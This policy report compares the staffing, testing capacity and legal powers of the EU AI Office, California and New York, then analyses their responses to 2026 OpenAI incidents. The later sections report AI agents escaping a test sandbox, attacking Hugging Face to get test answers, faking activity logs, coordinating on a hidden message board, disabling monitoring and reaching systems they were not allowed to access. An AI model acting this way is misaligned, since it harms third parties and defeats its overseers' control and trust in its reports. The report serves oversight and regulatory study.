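A developer is more likely to pay a penalty if the enforcer employs people who can find the violation and prove it. The AI Office has a few dozen specialists in advanced models and pays outside organisations to help test those models. California's attorney general has lawyers with long experience of suing large companies, but no publicly known team that could test a frontier model. New York plans to make developers pay for a specialist office.

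### What the AI Office's staff numbers mean

Many of the AI Office's employees do not supervise model providers. The European Commission lists six units in the office, and some of them promote AI research and innovation. Two units carry out most of the enforcement of the AI Act. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles the rules, and the AI Safety unit examines how providers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

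Published headcounts for the EU AI Office differ partly because they cover different groups. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), by a German member of the European Parliament, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* give figures for the whole office. Virkkunen later gave Parliament separate figures for the office and its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) covers only the unit that evaluates models, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* combines the safety and compliance units. The latest figure comes from the New York Times, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

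| Date | Group counted | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Whole office | About 85, including about 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole office | More than 125 | Transformer |
| Between April and July 2026 | Whole office | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Between April and July 2026 | AI Safety unit | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | Unit that evaluates models | 36 | Stan |
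| Late July 2026 | Safety and compliance units | 71 | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | AI Safety unit | About 40 | Uuk |

The figures of 36 and "more than 40" probably describe the same unit, with temporary or seconded staff counted differently. If 36 is right, the compliance unit has about 35 people. That unit also works on banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency rules, so fewer than 71 people work full-time on general-purpose models.

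Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 21 technical staff in the unit, and there may be others elsewhere in the office.

### Hiring and pay limits

The Commission wants to add about 40 people to the two units, which would increase their combined staff by more than half. However, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) states that the jobs depend on the 2027 budget and that the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment. The planned hires also include legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of them would be able to test a model. McNeil reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, but this may refer to the planned posts, which the Commission expected to fill during 2027.

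*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people. They would handle the extra work of centralised enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026) advertises for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit, who may spend much of the job organising the recruitment of lawyers and technical experts.

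Applicants for the 40 posts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general selection test. This excludes American and British specialists, who make up a large share of the field. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most. A fine can come up to ten years after the conduct, so an investigator may leave long before a difficult case ends.

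Pay at the AI Office follows a fixed scale of grades and steps, with allowances for circumstances such as moving abroad. The publication Transformer found salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000 in the office's recent job postings, taxed at a very low rate. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of those prefer to work in the United States, London or Paris.

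The office has nonetheless hired some very well-qualified people, including researchers from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has had more trouble filling senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the office still had no one in that post and no head of its safety unit. By late July 2026 it had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to Politis.

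### The EU's outside experts and testing tools

The Commission appointed its scientific panel in June 2026. Its members serve for two years and have experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on systemic risks, which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and how to evaluate them. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July. Its 60 members are independent advisers, so the AI Office cannot count on them as additional full-time investigators.

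Contractors do more of the practical work. A 2025 tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

For each risk, contractors help the AI Office work out how a model could cause serious harm and what test result should cause concern. They also build tests that only the Commission can see, because a developer may train its model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, making its score a poor measure of the model's abilities. On request, contractors can conduct red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model.

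The sixth lot covers testing infrastructure. The contractor provides software, cloud computing support and methods for testing models as agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. These tests are harder to run than written questions because they need a controlled environment in which the model can act.

The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI as partners. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will assess frontier models and brief the Commission regularly over three years. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, is developing the tests for sociotechnical risks.

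If the Commission appointed SaferAI to evaluate a model, the provider could object that SaferAI was not independent, because it helped organise the open letter that urged the Commission to enforce the Act firmly. The conflict rules described earlier focus on links between an expert and a provider, so SaferAI's advocacy would not clearly disqualify it.

The whole tender is worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If the six lots were equal and all lasted three years, each would receive about €500,000 a year. That would pay for a small team of specialists but not for many large experiments.

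The AI Office can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

### California's lawyers and emergency agency

There is much less public information about California's capacity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI names eight lawyers under Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. The most senior, Nicklas Akers, has led the office's consumer protection section for years, and one of the supervisors, Stacey Schesser, has run its privacy unit.

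Eight lawyers on one case cannot be compared directly with 36 people who supervise a whole industry. The complaint does not list investigators, paralegals or technical advisers, and the lawyers may have other cases. Bonta could also assign more people if the case went to trial. The California Department of Justice, which he runs, has thousands of employees, but most work in areas such as prosecuting crimes, forensic science and defending state agencies. The state has not widely publicised how much the department spends on consumer protection and privacy, or how many technologists those teams employ.

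SB 53 does not charge developers for the cost of enforcement, so a case under it must compete with the attorney general's other work for money and staff. Successful cases can help pay for later ones, because California reserves its share of penalties under the Unfair Competition Law for enforcing consumer protection laws. That money is unpredictable and arrives only after a case ends, so it would be a poor way to fund a permanent team of AI specialists.

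For a large case, the state can hire experts and private law firms. Texas used private firms in its cases against Meta and Google. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2010, in the lead paint litigation, that governments may pay private lawyers a share of the money they recover in a public nuisance case, as long as government lawyers stay in control. Paying this way lets a state bring a case it could not otherwise afford, but firms have little reason to take an SB 53 case that might bring in only $1 million.

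The Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, may have some relevant technical knowledge because it houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. Staff there could help judge how an AI agent broke into a computer network. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether its developer tested for this properly, requires different expertise. If AB 1 became law, the state would also have to find evaluators capable of working inside the large developers.

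### New York's specialist office and its attorney general

New York has a better way to pay for expertise, because the charges on large frontier developers that MultiState describes will fund its new office. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, already funds its supervision of banks and insurers largely by charging them. With this funding, the office can hire permanent staff without waiting to win in court, and the cost of even a fairly large team would be trivial for the developers.

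The department has also enforced cybersecurity rules for financial companies since 2017, and in 2019 it created a division for that work. Its staff know how to question a company about its security and test the answers against records. The department will still need to recruit people who understand frontier models, probably at salaries far below those in the AI industry.

The attorney general does not automatically gain this expertise. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the charges pay for the office within the department and that the office can choose which reports to share. If the office and the attorney general cooperate closely, the office's specialists could explain a technical violation to the lawyers who have to prove it.

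New York's attorney general also has some technical staff. The office has a Bureau of Internet and Technology, which brings cases about privacy, data security and online fraud, and a research and analytics department that employs data scientists. In 2021 it published an investigation into public comments sent to the federal communications regulator about internet rules. The office found that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake, including over 7 million that one college student had submitted using automated software. To do this, it had to analyse a huge set of records and trace how people had produced them. These skills would help investigators reconstruct what AI agents had done, but would be less useful for finding out what an unreleased model could do.

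### How the UK institute and the developers compare

The UK's AI Security Institute shows what a government can build when it can pay more than normal civil service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Transformer reports that the institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

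Even the UK institute has hired outside help with testing. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the British government's procurement site, records the contract, awarded in July 2025. The institute received 18 bids, so there was at least some competition for this kind of work.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body that cannot fine anyone, and developers let it test their models voluntarily. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The AI Office has fewer specialists but can demand the same kind of access. Much of the difference in size seems to be because the institute can pay well and hire foreigners, neither of which the Commission could easily do without changing its employment rules.

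Both enforcers have far less money than the companies they supervise. At its 2025 rate of spending, OpenAI would have spent the AI Office's €46.5 million in about 14 hours and the whole evaluation tender in less than three. Developers can also pay large outside law firms to contest each demand for information. The developers' safety teams work with models for months before release and can ask the people who trained them why a result looks odd, an advantage that is hard to buy.

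### Reading documents

The AI Office is good at reading technical reports, while state attorneys general are good at reading internal company correspondence. Suppose a developer reports that, in a test, its new model could not help make a biological weapon. A specialist at the AI Office would ask how many attempts the testers allowed, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on, because any of these could make a dangerous model look harmless. A state lawyer would look for evidence that the company had cut the test short, such as an email in which an employee complained about it.

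The AI Office is better equipped to judge a model's technical documentation because its specialists do this regularly and can compare what several providers submit. But its workload may be heavy. Mätzler notes that the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", were not that simple, and long questions tend to produce long answers.

State attorneys general are better equipped to find out what a company knew and whether its public statements matched what it knew. Their lawyers do this in ordinary fraud cases, where they compare advertisements with internal messages and question the people who wrote them. Much of this work requires little knowledge of AI, but it does require the documents, and OpenAI's thin response to California's subpoenas shows that they can be hard to get.

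### Testing a model

The AI Office is better equipped than a state attorney general to test a model. It has its own evaluators, contractors who can build private tests, and the legal power to demand access. It can also run the same tests on models from different companies. An attorney general would probably have to assemble a team for each case, persuade a judge to allow the experiments, and pay for the computing.

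Some of the EU's advantage does not yet exist in practice. FAR.AI's contract was only about six months old when the AI Office's powers took effect, and good tests take time to develop. According to Uuk, the New York Times also found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

Enforcers do not always need to run their own tests. If a developer skipped a test that it had promised in its framework, its own records will show the violation. Independent testing matters more when the developer did run the test and the dispute is over whether it was good enough. The AI Act covers inadequate testing more directly than SB 53 does.

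### Proving a case

State attorneys general have more relevant courtroom experience than the AI Office. In the pelvic mesh case, California's lawyers had to explain complicated medical evidence to a judge, show what Johnson & Johnson knew about the risks and prove how often the company had hidden them in its marketing. A case against an AI developer for misleading the public would have much the same structure, though the state would hire a computer scientist as its expert witness instead of a surgeon.

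The Commission can impose a fine without going to a judge, but its case must be able to survive an appeal to the Court of Justice. The AI Office can draw on Commission lawyers who have defended competition decisions against the world's largest companies, but neither they nor the court have dealt with a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The safety unit's specialists may also be unused to gathering evidence for litigation. A few striking results might convince a researcher that a model is dangerous, but a court will want to know exactly which version the researcher tested and whether someone else could repeat the experiment.

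On balance, an attorney general is better equipped to prove deception or a broken promise, while the Commission can supply its own technical evidence and so is better equipped to prove that a developer evaluated a model badly or failed to reduce a systemic risk.

### Whether outside help can make up the difference

Some critics think the AI Office is too small even with its contractors. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced for its responsibilities and says very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Transformer, Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people. Those two units would have about 111 if the Commission filled all 40 new posts and nobody left. Voss was still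 dissatisfied in autumn 2026 and said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology.

A similar criticism applies to the states. An attorney general may have excellent lawyers and still not know which technical documents to request or what is missing from the ones the company provides. The company's specialists would know, but the company pays them and its lawyers prepare them to testify.

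The main reply to concerns about staffing is that a regulator does not need to match a developer's staff. The AI Act requires providers to test their own models and document the results, so the AI Office can spend its time checking their work. Tax authorities and bank supervisors work similarly. The most capable models also come from a few companies. If the evaluation unit's 36 people focused on six developers, it could assign six people to each, not counting contractors. That might be enough to follow each company closely, though probably not to investigate several serious incidents at once.

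Compelled disclosure works best when investigators already know what to ask. Before 2026, a regulator might have requested the results of a developer's cybersecurity tests without asking whether the test environment could stop the model from reaching the internet. The company could have answered accurately and still left the regulator unaware of the most important problem. Experienced technical staff and whistleblowers are the best protection against this because they can point out what nobody has asked.

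Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but both enforcers and the developers would be hiring from the same small group. An organisation that depends on AI companies for contracts or early access to models may not want to testify against one. California's new framework for independent assessors and its register of AI auditors could eventually increase the number of evaluators, although companies may pay those assessors too.

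The enforcers could also help each other. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement. If California or New York could make such an agreement, the AI Office's test results might give the state technical evidence it could not produce itself. It is unclear whether a state attorney general would qualify. A developer that had handed over results to a regulator would also probably fight their use in an American court.

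## What the OpenAI incidents of 2026 showed about each enforcer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. By early December, California had sued OpenAI and the AI Office had sent it formal requests for information, but neither had made the company pay anything. California relied on its general laws because its emergency agency had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The AI Office could threaten a much larger fine than California could, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened.

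### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which prohibits developers from departing from their own frameworks. It argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model at that risk level, to prevent it from deceiving its developer or acting against instructions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

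OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model with strong hacking skills could also work on its own for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project was not persuaded that OpenAI had shown the model could not work on its own for long periods.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not say whether it was investigating. By early December, it had not announced any action over the release.

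The episode supports one argument for disclosure laws, because an outside group could compare a published promise with a published model report and object within days. It also shows how much a vague promise helps the company, since to win a penalty the state would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had misread its own document. The AI Office had no power to fine OpenAI at the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

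In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently to obtain answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

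Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. The direct damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. No regulator is known to have discovered any of these incidents.

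### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
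- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. That leaves deception, the only one of the four categories that requires no actual harm. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

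KQED says this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether a model would deceive its developer. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An attorney general could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, if the deception also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would reply that agents trying to cheat on a test does not amount to a risk of killing 50 people. The emergency agency's reading is reasonable, but no court has considered the question, and the attorney general decides whether to sue over a missing report.

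Even if SB 53 had required a report, California might not have learned of the attack much sooner, because OpenAI went public within days of learning that its agents were responsible. A duty to report escapes that caused no serious harm would have been more useful, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The public cannot know whether OpenAI's confidential risk summaries to the state mentioned any of the warning signs.

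A later incident may fit the definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

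New York's RAISE Act would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because its definition is much the same as the one in California's SB 53. New York's new office could fix this by writing a rule, but California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

### What METR could and could not investigate

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. They reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

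OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

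Those subjects matter most to an enforcer. To show that OpenAI was careless or misled people, a state needs to know what managers had learned by May or June and what they did about it. METR's work can help explain how the agents behaved, but OpenAI ruled out most questions about its own responsibility. Members of Congress also asked the company for records, with little success. Answering those questions therefore requires someone who can compel the company to hand over evidence.

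### The letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena

Thirteen days after OpenAI acknowledged its role, 15 state attorneys general sent Sam Altman a joint letter dated 3 August. Iowa's attorney general led the group, which included those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, while California's Rob Bonta, who later sued, is a Democrat. The group wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions and employees' concerns about testing. They also warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for destroying evidence, and demanded that the company protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

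The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run the tests safely. This was only a request, since they had no court order. It was also hard to reconcile with the AI Act's testing duties, and a developer that stops these tests may release a model without knowing how well it can hack. A demand for safer testing conditions would have been more compatible with OpenAI's duties in Europe.

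The letter relied on press reports and what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, so the states still needed their own evidence. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) makes 16 requests, including for the names of everyone involved in the test, all documents about the intrusion, and a detailed description of the safety measures. OpenAI must also identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents.

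An employee's ignored warning would be powerful evidence. But this last request covers any test and sets no starting date, so OpenAI would have good grounds to ask for a narrower one. As of early December, Alabama had not announced what it had received.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena sought more information about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law.

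On 16 November, less than seven weeks later, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its commercial arm, in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with flaws they could exploit and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

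The complaint also alleges that, in other incidents, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information and obtained administrator-level access to important systems inside OpenAI.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the state's account is right, the investigation revealed that OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of the known cases. The number does not show how dangerous those cases were, because an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have visited might count the same as one that attacked a company.

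California accuses OpenAI of repeated obstruction, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and responded to subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has not had to answer the accusation in court yet, and companies often negotiate for weeks over the scope of a subpoena. But a company that wanted to cooperate fully could have produced more in that time.

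#### The role of SB 53 in the suit

The suit brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither its caption nor the opening paragraphs summarising the case cite SB 53. It requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Xinhua's account of the relief sought includes no separate SB 53 penalty.

The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Both allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but an internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and SB 53 does not cover every misleading statement about safety.

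Bonta had good reason to sue under laws that allow injunctions, because the suit's main purpose seems to be changing how OpenAI tests its models. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution and any profits the company made from the violations.

The civil penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. California would probably win a large sum only if the judge counted violations by the number of people OpenAI's statements reached.

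#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards and to the independent investigation, and said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

OpenAI is right that the problem is wider, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Johnson adds that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to monitor or restrain the models they test. But a common practice can still be careless, and the suit also concerns what OpenAI told the public. In its reply, OpenAI does not explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the limits OpenAI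 placed on METR, which excluded many of the subjects California wants to know about.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, but its definition does not specifically mention cyberattacks. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is clearer and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. Brando Benifei complained that he learned of the attack from a corporate blog, which suggested that this system had not worked. The AI Office may still have known about the attack, since incident reports to it are confidential and Benifei, who sits in the Parliament, would not necessarily see them.

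The AI Office gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the attack. According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, the same day that Alabama announced its subpoena. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

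In mid-October Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had first reviewed documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these are the requests of 24 August or a later set.

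The AI Office therefore followed its stated preference for trying cooperation before compulsion. Its requests still carried a stronger threat than California's subpoena. If OpenAI had sent it the kind of response that California describes, the Commission could have started work on a fine of up to about $392 million for the incomplete answer alone. The AI Office has not disclosed what OpenAI told it, so outsiders can't tell whether the threat worked.

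On 16 November, the day California sued, the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office also presented a review of recent incidents and technical developments. By early December the Commission had not announced proceedings for a fine, a compulsory evaluation or any restriction on an OpenAI model.

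### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to the incidents. OpenAI's best argument rests on Article 2, which exempts work on a model before it reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the attack happened during a test.

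Substantial arguments also support applying Article 55's duties before a model's release. The article's reference to risks from a model's "development" would add little if the duties covered only what happens after release. The duty to notify the Commission about a highly capable model can also arise months before anyone can buy it. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers should manage systemic risk throughout that life.

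These points apply most strongly to a model that the company eventually releases in Europe. The AI Office can then ask how the company tested the model, and the company's answer should include any escape. They apply less strongly to a model that the company only uses internally, because placing a model on the market is part of the Act's definition of a provider.

The Commission may not have to rely on the unreleased model. OpenAI said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the attorneys general's letter treats as a separate model. If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by July, the Commission could argue that the company already owed the full set of duties for it. OpenAI might answer that the agents ran on an experimental version with safeguards removed. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to comment on which versions are available in the EU.

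Another argument for applying the Act is that Article 2 does not exempt testing in "real-world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside. A court might therefore be reluctant to treat an accident as a planned trial.

Timing creates a separate difficulty. OpenAI's duties were already in force in July, but the Commission's power to fine it began only on 2 August, so OpenAI could object that a fine for the July attack would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on security weaknesses that continued after that date, or on a misleading answer to one of its requests.

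The threat of a recall is also poorly suited to this kind of incident, because the Commission cannot recall a model that the company has not yet put on the market. A demand for better containment would be more useful, but the Commission would have to evaluate a model first.

California's case does not depend on when a model reaches the market. The Unfair Competition Law covers what OpenAI told the public about its testing, and an activity can be a public nuisance even if nothing is sold. The state still has to persuade a court that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance and that the company's safety statements were connected to its business. Both enforcers are relying on broad readings of their laws, but only California has asked a court to rule on its reading.

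### Speed, information and results

The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Enforcer | Main steps | Days after 21 July | Information known to have been obtained | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 15 states | Joint letter | 13 | None published | Demands to preserve evidence and stop certain tests |
| Alabama | Subpoena announced | 34 | None published | Investigation |
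| AI Office | First formal requests to providers | 34 | None published | No proceedings announced |
| California | Subpoena, then lawsuit | 71 and 118 | Admission of more than 80 losses of control | Lawsuit seeking court orders and penalties |

The AI Office sent formal requests more than five weeks before California served the subpoena it announced on 1 October. Its existing team and standing list of providers probably helped. California then moved faster from questions to a public accusation. The Commission would reach a comparable stage only when it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.

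The difference in results is smaller than it looks because California's complaint contains only allegations. If the case takes years, the Commission could still impose a fine before the state wins a judgment.

The information each enforcer obtained is harder to compare, because the AI Office works confidentially while California published its most damaging discovery in a lawsuit. Because of that lawsuit, customers, investors and other regulators now know that OpenAI's public list of incidents was incomplete, and the AI Office can ask the company about the missing ones. If the AI Office received a full list in September, it may understand the problem better than California does, but outsiders cannot use what it learned.

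The AI Office sent questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as a supervisor of the whole industry should, and it can compare their answers. California has sued only OpenAI, which gives some support to the company's complaint about being singled out, although a state with limited staff has good reason to begin with the largest known attack.

Most of the detailed public evidence still comes from Hugging Face, journalists, METR and OpenAI. The main exception is California's figure of more than 80 incidents, which the state obtained without the underlying documents. Bonta's lawyers can use discovery in the lawsuit to demand those documents, including records from May and June that METR could not examine.

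## Whether politics or the courts will keep the powers from being used

Fear of American tariffs is more likely than any court to keep the Commission from using its powers. Most state attorneys general have a political interest in suing AI companies, but Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and federal judges could strike down parts of them. Neither Congress nor the courts could easily stop a state from using its general consumer law, which Florida and California have relied on so far.

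### American trade pressure on the Commission

The US government has attacked the EU's digital rules since early in President Donald Trump's second term. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. Two months later the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

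In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested in Brussels that the United States could ease its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, called this blackmail. After the Commission fined X that December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

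The Commission says publicly that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate companies in its own market and that its digital laws are not negotiable. It has continued to fine American companies, most recently Google in July 2026. But trade politics has affected at least the timing of its fines. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, reportedly objected because a tariff deal with Washington was not yet secure. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later than planned. Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day, but the Commission did not withdraw the fine.

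These cases suggest that threats delay fines more than they prevent them. However, nobody outside the Commission knows which investigations it decided not to open, or whether its fines would have been larger without the threats.

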